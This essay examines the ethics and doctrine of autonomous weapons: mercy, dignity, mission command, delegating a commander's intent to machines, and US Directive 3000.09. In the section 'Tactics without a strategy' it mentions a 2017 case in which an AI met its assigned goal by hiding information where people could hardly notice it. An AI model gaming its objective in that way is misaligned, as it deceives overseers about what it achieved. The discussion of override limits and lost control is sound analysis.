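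Danaher shows that preferring an attacker who acts for good reasons might lead to more attacks on the wrong targets. He imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgement but selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene. A machine with no moral reasons selects the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. In a thousand attacks, the soldier would select 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the additional 150 deaths to the victims' families by saying that the soldier meant well.

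The unease about the racist may also have a simpler source, which is a prediction that he will behave badly. People who hate an ethnic group tend to harm its members when nobody is watching, so it is reasonable to distrust him even if his record is clean. The example stipulates that he will never break the rules, but intuitions do not easily adjust to this. To the extent that the unease comes from such a prediction, it does not carry over to a machine that behaves well, because a weapon has no hatred that might later change its behaviour.

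Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human being kills a combatant. Two of the three seem to have felt this difficulty themselves.

### The man holding up his trousers

Mercy is a different kind of explanation because it concerns people who are spared. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights but did not shoot. Philosophers call these the "naked soldier" cases because one of the enemies was taking a bath. Others were smoking or enjoying the sun. All were lawful targets, since the law of war allows attacks on enemy soldiers even when they are doing nothing dangerous.

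Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, quote the best-known case, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and he felt that a man holding up his trousers "isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature. He admitted that he also held back because he was a poor shot and was unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards.

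Orwell judged the man correctly and had no doubt that he was an enemy. A perfect sensor would have given him no new information about the target. The case is so a purer example of discretion than the encounter with the girl on the mountain, where the soldiers were less sure of the facts. Walzer concluded that these refusals, though the rules do not require them, are central to what it means to recognise that an enemy has a right to life.

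Sparing an enemy can also get other people killed. The man Orwell spared may have shot one of Orwell's friends the next day, and a commander could reasonably think that Orwell had no right to take that risk on behalf of the others. Walzer's cases show that soldiers sometimes spare a lawful target, and most readers admire them for it, but the cases don't settle whether it would be good for soldiers to do so often.

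### The capacity to do otherwise

Drawing on cases like these, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) that a soldier, unlike a machine, can choose not to carry out an order. A person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers has decided that some of them will die, and the weapon then selects which ones. Any soldier carrying out the attack could still change their mind on seeing the target, but nobody can do so once an autonomous weapon is on its way.

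One objection is that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared during combat, so it is unclear why it would be wrong for a machine to kill them. Leveringhaus answers that rights are only part of morality. It may be permissible to kill a man and still be better not to, especially when he has done nothing except be in the wrong place.

Leveringhaus takes more seriously the objection that modern weapons removed most of this freedom long ago. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed assigned coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. He replies that those pilots still had to decide whether to press the button. He accepts that if the human part in an attack is very small, his argument also counts against many established weapons.

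His argument applies most clearly to weapons that nobody can recall. An artillery shell is beyond recall for perhaps a minute, while an autonomous weapon might be beyond recall for days. If the autonomous weapon had a radio link and somebody was watching, that person could call off an attack even though the machine had chosen the target. How long the weapon is beyond recall and whether anyone is watching therefore seem to matter more than its autonomy.

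Leveringhaus thinks that, since nobody owes an enemy soldier mercy, saving enough lives could justify giving up the human capacity to show it. He therefore does not claim to have shown that autonomous weapons are always wrong. But defenders of the weapons would have to prove that they would really save those lives.

### The freedom to do less than the law allows

Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, turn the same idea into a legal argument. They assume that autonomous weapons obey every rule of war at least as well as soldiers do. Lawyers do not dispute their first premise, that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. The law treats killing as something war may make necessary, and lets soldiers and their commanders decide how much of the permission to use. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would use it against every lawful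 target, all the time.

A comparison of legal violations alone would miss this effect. In the invented figures below, soldiers and machines each encounter 1,000 lawful targets, and the soldiers spare 30 of them.

| | Lawful targets killed | Civilians killed by mistake | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 970 | 20 | 990 |
| Machines | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The machines make half as many mistakes as the soldiers but kill twenty more people. This result depends on how many lawful targets the soldiers spare. If they spared only five, the machines would kill fewer people in total.

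The professors rest their case on the link between choice and dignity rather than on numbers. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that a dignified life includes being able to shape it through one's own decisions. In their view, a soldier who may decline to shoot is more than a component in a machine, and the person in his sights keeps some hope of being spared. If an autonomous weapon takes the soldier's place, they argue, that person's fate is settled when somebody activates it. The soldier need not act from compassion, they say, because even a whim would keep the outcome open.

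This last claim is hard to accept as it stands. Engineers could program a weapon to spare one target in every hundred at random. The people it targeted would have some reason for hope, and nobody could know beforehand whom it would kill, but hardly anyone would say that this restored human dignity. Orwell's restraint seems to matter because he saw a fellow creature and responded to him. If so, the argument depends on the compassion that the professors tried to do without, and it is open to the objection that soldiers' other feelings lead them to do harm.

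A machine also probably need not use all the force the law allows. Rules of engagement are often narrower than the law, and a commander could give a weapon an even narrower target profile. Arkin's governor would attack a lawful target only if the mission required it. So people can show restraint in advance, but only towards categories they think of, such as convoys or men without rifles, and nobody would have thought to include men holding up their trousers.

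Shany and Shereshevsky then ask whether existing law already requires human control, meaning that a person can intervene in the particular attack. They find no explicit rule in the law of war. The Martens clause, which is more than a century old, appeals to "the laws of humanity" where treaties are silent, and lawyers could read a requirement into it. But governments might use equally vague appeals to military necessity to justify more violence. They think human rights law offers better support, because the UN Human Rights Committee has interpreted the right to life as including a life with dignity. The law of war normally takes precedence in battle because it is more specialised, but they argue that it does not address this aspect of dignity, so human rights law should fill the gap. They are not sure that states will agree, and would prefer a new treaty.

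They accept that weapons that greatly reduced the suffering of war might be justified despite their argument. They also accept that the argument would be weaker if engineers built a machine that imitated human restraint, although somebody would have programmed that restraint too. They see few signs that any state plans to build such a machine.

### Somebody to appeal to

Other writers begin with the person who is killed. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a person facing an autonomous weapon becomes an object for destruction, with no way to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued that justice depends on human judgement, so people cannot delegate it to an automatic process. Shany and Shereshevsky cite both men but think such arguments don't make clear how programmers' decision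 to let a weapon make a lawful attack differs morally from a soldier's decision to make one.

Leveringhaus makes a similar point with a mortar. Its crew fires towards enemy positions and kills whoever happens to be there. Nobody considers those people as individuals, and they have no chance to plead for their lives. If that does not violate their dignity, he sees no reason why an autonomous weapon's choice of one soldier over another would. If both violate dignity, so does a great deal of ordinary killing in war. He accepts that some ways of killing soldiers are too cruel to allow, as the ban on blinding lasers suggests, but a bullet causes the same injury whether a person or a machine fires it.

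The comparison with a mortar is weaker at close range. A man in a trench half a mile away loses nothing if a machine replaces the mortar crew, because he could not have appealed to them anyway. A driver at a checkpoint can hold up a child, shout or weep, and a sentry who sees it may be moved. If Heyns is right that the possibility of an appeal matters, the driver loses something real when a machine replaces the sentry. Asaro's argument is harder to apply even at the checkpoint, because a soldier who shoots at an attacker is not judging him as a court would.

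The driver may also care much more about surviving than about who decides. If he could choose between a lane with a soldier who wrongly shot two drivers in 10,000 and a lane with a machine that wrongly shot one, he would have a strong reason to choose the machine. Heyns could answer that dignity does not depend on what people would choose for themselves, but it would still be strange to protect the driver's dignity by making him more likely to die.

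In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow thinks that using autonomous weapons against infantry or insurgents in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds that the usual criticisms do not show that every use would be wrong, and he looks for a deeper basis for the objection.

### Cruelty and refusal

A soldier who is free to show mercy also has opportunities for cruelty. About one in ten of the American troops surveyed in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property, while nobody has comparable figures for mercy. Heller argues that anyone who counts a soldier's compassion in his favour must also count the times he fails to show it and deliberately kills a civilian. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this problem, but they can reply that the law already forbids cruelty and permits mercy, so the freedom to show mercy does not include a freedom to be cruel.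 Even so, replacing the soldier with a machine removes his opportunities for both.

It might be possible to remove only one of them. Arkin's governor can block an attack but cannot start one, so in principle engineers could connect it to a soldier's rifle. The soldier would decide whether to fire, and the software would stop him if the target was clearly a prisoner or a child. He could still choose to spare anyone. But a false alarm could leave him unable to defend himself, so the software would have to be extremely reliable before soldiers would accept it.

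Leveringhaus writes that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders, but gives no figures. The most famous figure comes from the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed after the Second World War that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical battle. Historians have found little evidence that he collected the data to support this claim. Soldiers may also hold fire because they are afraid, cannot see a target or do not want to reveal their position, so even a reliable figure would not measure how often they held fire out of mercy.

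Declining to kill a lawful target is different from refusing an unlawful order. Under the law of war, Orwell was free to hold his fire, although an army may punish a soldier who disobeys a lawful order to attack. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, such as one to shoot prisoners. At My Lai in 1968, several American soldiers refused to take part in killing Vietnamese villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of civilians and got the civilians out. Most of the soldiers ordered to kill did not refuse, and hundreds of people died.

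Even rare refusals can make a difference. If 100 soldiers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing a criminal order, the chance that at least one refused would be 87 per cent. The real chance would be lower, because soldiers in a unit influence each other. A soldier who refused might report the crime or, like Thompson, interrupt it. If the order went to 100 identical machines instead, either all of them would carry it out or none would.

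Engineers can program a machine to refuse orders, and it would do so without fear of punishment. The built-in prohibitions in Arkin's governor are meant to work this way, but his design also lets an operator switch constraints off, and people with the right permission can rewrite the ones that come from the law of war. A government planning a massacre would then need the cooperation of a few people with access to the software, instead of the hundreds of soldiers it needs now. This objection applies however well autonomous weapons judge, because it concerns orders from people who do not want good judgement.

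### A duty to use the safer weapon

If a machine makes fewer mistakes, an army that keeps using soldiers will kill people it could have spared. In the earlier example, the machine wrongly killed five fewer people than soldiers did in every 1,000 tense encounters. Anyone who prefers soldiers in those encounters has to think that having humans make the thousand decisions is worth five lives. Leveringhaus, Shany and Shereshevsky all accept that the machine should be used if it would save enough lives, but do not say how many would be enough. A strict defender of dignity would reject the machine however many lives it would save.

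The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further than most defenders of autonomous weapons. He thinks unbiased robots would perfect the rule of law, because the people who enforce it are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. But his argument assumes that the law is a complete guide to whom soldiers should kill, and Walzer's cases suggest it isn't. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes the more modest claim that states should not ban the weapons, and leaves open whether using them would be right all things considered.

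If the machine judges only as well as the soldier, keeping the soldier does not cause more civilian deaths, but it does put the soldier's own life at risk. A weak moral objection to delegation may therefore not be enough to settle the matter. In 2010 Strawser argued that commanders should not expose their soldiers to potentially lethal risks that serve no purpose, and he and two colleagues later found the same reasoning compelling for autonomous weapons. On that view, an army needs a good reason to post a sentry where a machine could stand.

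A remotely controlled weapon may avoid the choice between protecting soldiers and showing mercy, since its operator can show mercy from a safe place. The argument for full autonomy is therefore strongest where the radio link fails or an attack comes too fast for anyone to respond. Omand's main example is a warship facing a swarm of drones, where nobody on the other side is asking for mercy. At a checkpoint, an army would have to show that remote control was impractical before it could say that it needed an autonomous gun to protect its soldiers.

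### Which of these arguments could evidence change?

| Argument | Facts that would strengthen or weaken it | What no test of the machine can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write moral judgement as rules | Whether trained machines handle unforeseen cases as well as people do | Whether good behaviour amounts to judgement |
| Machines cannot act for the right reasons | How often soldiers act from hatred or revenge | Whether the killer's reasons matter if the target is the same |
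| Soldiers can show mercy or refuse | How often they do, and who can change a machine's rules | Whether the freedom has value when nobody uses it |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Whether people at close range really can appeal to a soldier | Whether dignity requires a human decision |
| Armies must use the safer weapon | Error rates, and how many more encounters machines would have | How many lives a human decision is worth |

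It would help most to know how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, but this is one of the hardest facts to find out. Armies record shots, injuries and deaths, but a soldier who lowers his rifle usually has nothing to report. If he disobeyed an order, he also has a reason to keep quiet. Researchers could ask veterans anonymously, as the surveys in Iraq asked about mistreatment, though people more readily remember when they were merciful than when they were cruel.

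## How do armed forces try to pass a commander's intent to machines?

Armies need soldiers who will sometimes depart from their orders, usually for practical reasons rather than out of mercy. If a bridge is down or the radio fails, someone junior has to work out what the commander would want. Mission command is meant for these situations, and officers who expect to command autonomous weapons are now trying to extend it to software.

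### Orders that leave room

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the doctrine to Prussian reformers who began their work after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, thought no plan was certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to set the objective and leave the tactical details to the people on the spot.

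American commanders today state their intent for an operation, which covers its purpose and end state and may also set out key tasks for the whole force. They write it themselves, keep it to a short paragraph and, if possible, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask about it. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the written order.

A subordinate follows the plan until it no longer suits the situation, and then does whatever will best achieve her commander's intent. The manual calls this disciplined initiative and makes it a duty. She should tell her commander first if there is time. If she can't reach him, or an opportunity would pass while she tried, she must depart from her orders.

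This takes trust in both directions. A commander gives more freedom to people who have shown good judgement, and they use it if they believe he will support them when a reasonable decision turns out badly. He also has to accept risk, because waiting for perfect information can be more dangerous than acting without it. He remains responsible for what they do even when he delegates his authority to them.

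The manual's best example is the American parachute assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the 3,400 men far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby enemy forces. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. Nobody had planned those attacks, but the men knew the drop was meant to shield the troops landing from the sea.

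Mission command answers the problem in Krulak's essay because it gives the decision to the person who can see the barricade, after training her to make it. But the paratroopers were attacking enemy soldiers, which took initiative and courage but little judgement about strangers. The manual also tells commanders to consider legal and ethical ambiguity when they decide how much control to keep. A checkpoint has plenty of both, so a nervous commander could cite the doctrine to justify keeping the decision to himself. Practice has also fallen short of the doctrine. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Townsend, who headed the Army's training and doctrine command, admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere".

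### The general with a video feed

*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes how technology gave "strategic corporals", or junior soldiers, more power over the outcome of a campaign, but also let generals make junior soldiers' decisions. A four-star general told Singer, with some pride, that he had spent two hours watching live video from a Predator. He saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound and armed men come and go, and concluded that it was a legitimate target. He then ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb himself.

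Singer collected many such stories. Four generals told one battalion commander in Iraq where to put his units during a single battle. A special forces captain was hunting an escaped insurgent when a brigadier general, watching from Baghdad, radioed him about where to place individual soldiers. Generals in England gave in to the same temptation when they telegraphed daily plans to the Crimea, but video also makes distant officers feel that they can see what is going on. In Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live pictures of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans because the plan had Americans there.

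The general with the Predator was in some ways well placed to decide. He would have had to answer for any civilians he killed, he knew his own intent better than anyone else did, and nobody was shooting at him. He took two hours over a judgement that a sentry has to make in a few seconds. But he was doing a junior officer's job, and nobody was doing his in the meantime. Waiting for senior officers can also get people killed. An Air Force officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives had sat in an e-mail queue for six hours. A former Predator squadron commander worried about lieutenants who learn to leave decisions to headquarters and then become colonels without ever having made any.

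Singer wants generals to learn when to step in and when to leave a decision alone. AI may make that harder. Air University's *Mission Command*, a research guide for officers, warns that senior commanders who have the same information as their forward units may give up mission command for the sake of speed.

A general in Baghdad cannot interfere with an autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link, but using the weapon is still an extreme form of the tactical general's habit of deciding for soldiers on the ground. Whoever wrote the weapon's target profile made the corporal's decisions before anybody reached the roadblock, and knew less about the scene than a general watching it on video.

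### Judgement at every rank

The political scientist James Johnson thinks AI will make human judgement more important, and not only among generals. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) starts from the work of John Boyd, an American military theorist who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Officers often cite Boyd to argue that the faster side wins. Johnson considers orientation the most important step. People orient themselves by using their culture, past experience and current circumstances to make sense of what they have observed. He argues that AI can speed up image recognition, navigation and logistics, but that it relies on patterns in past data, and war keeps producing situations with no close precedent.

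Johnson rejects the idea of giving machines the small tactical decisions and keeping strategy for people. Small decisions can have strategic effects, and when a commander relies on a machine's predictions, it becomes hard to tell where prediction ends and judgement begins. Johnson therefore wants people involved throughout the chain of command, including junior leaders with initiative, flexibility and empathy.

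Johnson's article also contains a difficulty for his own view. He draws on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated systems such as power plants and argued that complex systems need people on the spot to deal with surprises, but that systems in which one failure quickly sets off another need central control. A network of fast autonomous weapons would need both at once. Neither a sergeant nor a general can intervene in an exchange of fire that lasts two seconds, so putting human judgement at every rank helps only if the machines are slow enough for somebody to use it.

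Johnson argues mostly from theory, and he assumes that machines cannot do what he values in people. The social tests of 2026 support his view of current models, but several of those models were improving from one version to the next. His objection to dividing tactics from strategy is stronger, because a machine's small decisions could have large effects even if it made them well.

### Key tasks for a jammed drone

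Jamming has made this a practical problem, because most drones still depend on an operator and become useless when an enemy cuts the radio link. Drones that can fly alone usually follow a rigid plan. Corbett (2025), in *Commander's Intent for Machines*, proposes loading them with a version of the commander's intent before launch. The article, also published in a Modern War Institute (2025) collection, works through a hypothetical case in which a ground unit has to find enemy weapons and direct artillery at them.

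The commander gives the drone a list of target types in order of importance, the areas where they are likely to be, and the key tasks it should carry out if it loses contact. When the enemy jams the link, the drone takes these steps:

1. It flies to each of the areas in turn. If GPS has failed too, it works out its position from motion sensors and from a map that it builds of its surroundings.
2. Its software compares the video with the target list.
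3. If it recognises a listed target, it estimates the coordinates.
4. It flies back to where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until contact returns.
5. It sends the coordinates, and the operator gives it the same intent again or a new one.

The drone can vary how it navigates and when it turns back, but not what it looks for. The drone itself doesn't fire, but the artillery probably will. Corbett says the necessary techniques exist, but no military drone combined them in 2025. Language software might also extract the tasks from a commander's written intent, though researchers had hardly tried this with military orders.

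Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of an intent to turn into instructions. But this leaves out the purpose, which a soldier uses to judge when a task is no longer worth doing. A lost link triggers the drone's change in behaviour, whereas a soldier using disciplined initiative adapts because the plan has failed. If the enemy's launchers had gone and a field hospital now stood in their place, the drone would finish its search and report no targets, but a soldier would mention the hospital. This may not matter much for reconnaissance, because somebody can examine the drone's report before the guns fire.

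### Limits written before launch

Retired General Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan propose delegating far more in a Foreign Affairs essay of March 2026, also available as QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). They expect formations of air, ground and sea machines to coordinate attacks with one another, and think the side that waits for human approval will lose. They would therefore have a commander program the formation beforehand with the mission's boundaries, time limits, permitted targets, prohibited actions and conditions for calling it off. The machines could then respond to events and to one another by choosing among the actions she had authorised.

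In one of their examples, the machines may attack enemy armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor but need a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If such buildings were scattered at random, the machines would need confirmation on about 8 per cent of the ground with one building per ten square kilometres, 54 per cent with one per square kilometre, and 91 per cent with three per square kilometre. (The formula is 1 − e^(−0.785*d*), where 0.785 is the area in square kilometres of a circle with a 500-metre radius and *d* is the number of buildings per square kilometre.) The same order therefore lets the machines act without confirmation in most of the open country but very little of a city, which is probably what a careful commander would want.

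Petraeus and Flanagan also want people to keep judging whether a strike serves or undermines political objectives. This is harder to combine with their proposal than they suggest. Krulak argued that a corporal's shot can have political consequences, so a commander who lets machines decide every shot inside a corridor also gives up some of that judgement.

An older proposal needs less programming. In 2017 Brian Michelson, a US Army officer, argued in The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, that armies already know how to give a subordinate more or less freedom. A commander could do the same for an armed robot by using three orders from air defence:

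- **Weapons hold:** fire only when fired upon.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as enemy.
- **Weapons free:** fire at anything not identified as friendly.

The commander could also require the robot to be more certain of a target where there were many civilians. Within these settings, the robot would select its own targets. If it killed the wrong people, the Army would investigate as it does now. Michelson imagines a robot helicopter that mistakenly attacks civilians and compares it with the crewed American gunship that struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people. He would hold the commander accountable in both cases.

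Officers already know these orders, so they would find them easy to use. On a road, though, "anything not identified as friendly" includes every civilian. Michelson's comparison with human subordinates also assumes that a commander can learn how far to trust a particular robot. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability*, in the Australian Army Journal, describes machines that an army can modify between engagements, and Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. A robot that a commander watched in training last month may therefore behave differently today. Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) summarises a related argument, that armies should consider how well a model fits into a team with people as well as how reliable it is.

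*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, another article in the Australian Army Journal, defines an autonomous system as one that selects and carries out actions towards the commander's intent without continuous direction, but within constraints and with an override. It models delegation on artillery, where Australian gunners let a computer calculate how to aim but check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. Under this approach, the commander sets the constraints and the machine may vary its actions, but a person keeps control of any lethal effect. The article treats defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles separately from machines that attack people.

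Recent American writing is mostly about software that advises. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski wants AI to combine data and predict outcomes while leaders keep the critical decisions. The commander would still give the intent to people, who would act on it when orders are late or incomplete. Ropelewski worries that leaders who rely on a program's recommendations will lose their initiative. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), Jensen and Kwon imagine an infantry company of 2028 whose platoons combine soldiers with autonomous vehicles carrying mortars and attack drones. Some of the soldiers who know the intent would then be close to the machines.

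According to Petraeus and Flanagan, the American services still had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations in March 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026) reports that a manual on using small drones was forthcoming that month.

### When nobody can confirm or override

Under mission command, a soldier who loses radio contact gains freedom to act because she no longer has to ask for permission. Giving a machine the same freedom is much riskier, and the proposals handle the problem differently.

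If a formation lost contact with its commander, Petraeus and Flanagan would have it continue within its limits until contact returned or the mission ended. They warn commanders to program fail-safes in advance. A rule that requires confirmation before firing near a school would have to become a ban on firing there, because nobody could give the confirmation. The enemy could exploit this by parking tanks beside a school and jamming the link. Commanders who lost battles that way would be tempted to relax the rule.

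Michelson offers no separate procedure for a broken link, though he notes that the Pentagon's directive restricted the selection of new targets while the link was down. Presumably the last setting would stay in force. That is tolerable for "weapons hold", but if the setting was "weapons free", nobody could change it when civilians appeared. The Australian definition suggests instead that the machine should not attack people during a broken link unless somebody beside it can stop it, because a distant commander cannot override a machine she cannot reach.

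### One order at a crossroads

Suppose a commander orders a unit to hold a crossroads from 6.00 to 10.00 so that a supply convoy can pass. The purpose is to get food and fuel to a town the enemy has nearly cut off, and to keep the goodwill of the people along the road. At 8.30 about 300 refugees arrive from the east, on foot, with handcarts and a few tractors. The convoy is twenty minutes away, and the enemy is jamming the radio.

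If a sergeant and ten soldiers hold the crossroads, the sergeant knows that it matters only because of the convoy. The refugee column is about 600 metres long and moves at 4 kilometres an hour, so it will pass in nine minutes. She waves it through, though she could have taken the order literally and turned the refugees back. She asks an old man what he is running from, and he tells her there are tanks in the next village. She sends two soldiers down the road to warn the convoy and moves the rest to where they can stop the tanks.

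A tired sergeant could make things worse. If she suspected that there were fighters among the refugees and fired a warning shot, people might abandon their carts on the road that the convoy needs. Mission command lets her make the decision, but it doesn't improve her judgement.

Now give the order to a group of autonomous guns, with limits of the kind that Petraeus and Flanagan describe.

| Part of the order | Limit that a planner can write | Decision that depends on the purpose |
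|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only within 400 metres of the crossroads | Whether to meet the tanks further east |
| Time | Stop at 10.00 | Whether to stay if the convoy is late |
| Target | Attack only enemy armoured vehicles | Whether a wrecked tank would block the convoy's route |
| Prohibited action | Do not fire if anyone is on foot within 100 metres of the target | Whether the refugees should cross, wait or take another road |
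| Lost link | Stay in place and hold fire | Whether to send a warning to the convoy |

If the sensors work, these limits protect the refugees, perhaps better than a frightened sergeant would. But the guns could also "hold" the crossroads all morning while 300 people sat on it, and the convoy would not get through.

The planner can close any gap she thinks of in time. She might replace "stop at 10.00" with "stop when the last lorry has passed". But if the convoy took another road, that condition would never be met and the guns would stay active. Adding "and never after noon" fixes that, but the guns would then be inactive when a convoy arrived at ten past twelve. A fixed limit is easy to check and makes the guns predictable, but the planner can only guess what the purpose will require.

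Under the other proposals, a robot set to "weapons free" would fire on the refugees because it could not identify them as friendly. A robot set to "weapons hold" would leave them alone until someone among them fired at it. The 500-metre rule would not help, because a map of schools and hospitals would not show a column of refugees. Corbett's drone might fly over the scene and report only the tanks.

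A language model given the text of the order might well suggest letting the refugees cross, since people on a road are a common problem. But such models have given different answers to the same question in simulated crises, and nobody knows what unexpected situation will come next. An army could let the model propose only actions that involve no force, such as directing people over a loudspeaker or sending a drone to find the convoy, while the fixed limits still controlled the guns. The model's mistakes would then waste time and perhaps lose the convoy, but it could not order the guns to fire.

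### Tactics without a strategy

Even a machine that got the convoy through might not help to win the war. In his 2019 article *The Digital Maginot Line*, Michael Ferguson, then a US Army captain, argues that autonomous weapons can detach fighting from the human ends it is supposed to serve. He compares faith in such weapons with France's faith in the fortifications that German armies bypassed in 1940. New weapons can strike faster, from further away and at less risk to their users, but that does not settle what the strikes are meant to achieve. He notes that the United States had already struggled to turn its many tactical victories into strategic success.

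Ferguson also considers what happens after the fighting. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who thought forces with no direct impact on the enemy's population would have little chance to shape the political order that followed. Ferguson adds that Alexander the Great conquered Asia more by winning people over than by winning battles. He also cites a 2017 case in which engineers from Google and Stanford found that an AI program had met its assigned goal by hiding information where people could hardly notice it. He fears military systems that create the same illusion of success. A report that the crossroads was "held" would be a simple version of this illusion, even if the system hid nothing.

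History supports Ferguson less than he suggests. One of his own examples is the American bombing of North Vietnam, which began in 1965 without an agreed end state, even though people planned it and flew the aircraft. Petraeus and Flanagan add that American ground forces in Vietnam pursued a failing strategy for years before changing it, so putting soldiers among the population does not ensure a sensible plan. Much of Ferguson's objection also applies to missiles and remote-controlled robots.

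Autonomy also adds a difficulty, because soldiers send information up the chain of command as well as carrying orders down it. The sergeant at the crossroads learned about the tanks by asking an old man a question that was not in her orders. She might also have learned that the refugees blamed her own side for shelling their village, which her commander would need to know if he cared about their goodwill. The guns would have recorded the column's size, speed and direction, but they would not have asked people why they had left home unless somebody had decided beforehand that they should.

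## Does a human supervisor keep judgement in the decision?

An army could have someone monitor the guns at the crossroads on a screen, notice the refugees and decide what to do about them. Most proposals for using autonomous weapons near civilians include a human supervisor like this, who either must approve each attack or can stop one. The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor is distracted, because a gun that requires her approval waits until she responds, while one she can only veto fires without her.

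### What the American directive requires

Both versions of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012 and 2023), require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. It quotes an American government paper from 2018 that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgement for every situation. The familiar phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither version of the directive. The Washington research institute CSIS pointed out its absence before the 2023 revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

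A commander could therefore comply by thinking carefully about the place, the hours and the target profile, and then switching on an autonomous gun that would select which people to shoot during the night.

The directive relies on reviews more than on supervision. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces field them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or get an operator's input. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles. A gun at Hernandez's roadblock would select people, so it would need both approvals, but it could then fire without further human approval.

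The two versions differ in several details that bear on supervision:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Supervised defensive weapons that need no senior review | May not select people as targets | May select only equipment, but may now also defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not select new targets | No such clause |
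| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | Does not repeat this exception, though another clause requires a legal review |

Removing the clause on communications may change little. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon designed to pick its own targets when the link fails counts as autonomous, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption covers it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person.

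On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a limited update because people still disagree about what the term "autonomous weapons" covers.

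The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says a new chapter describes a future shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, because the official was describing current practice. The directive would allow that practice to change.

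It is also unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and the guidelines are not binding. But Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of the weapons it covers, and people who do not know whether it will happen are unlikely to have planned for it.

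### A command for many machines

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to supply cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers.

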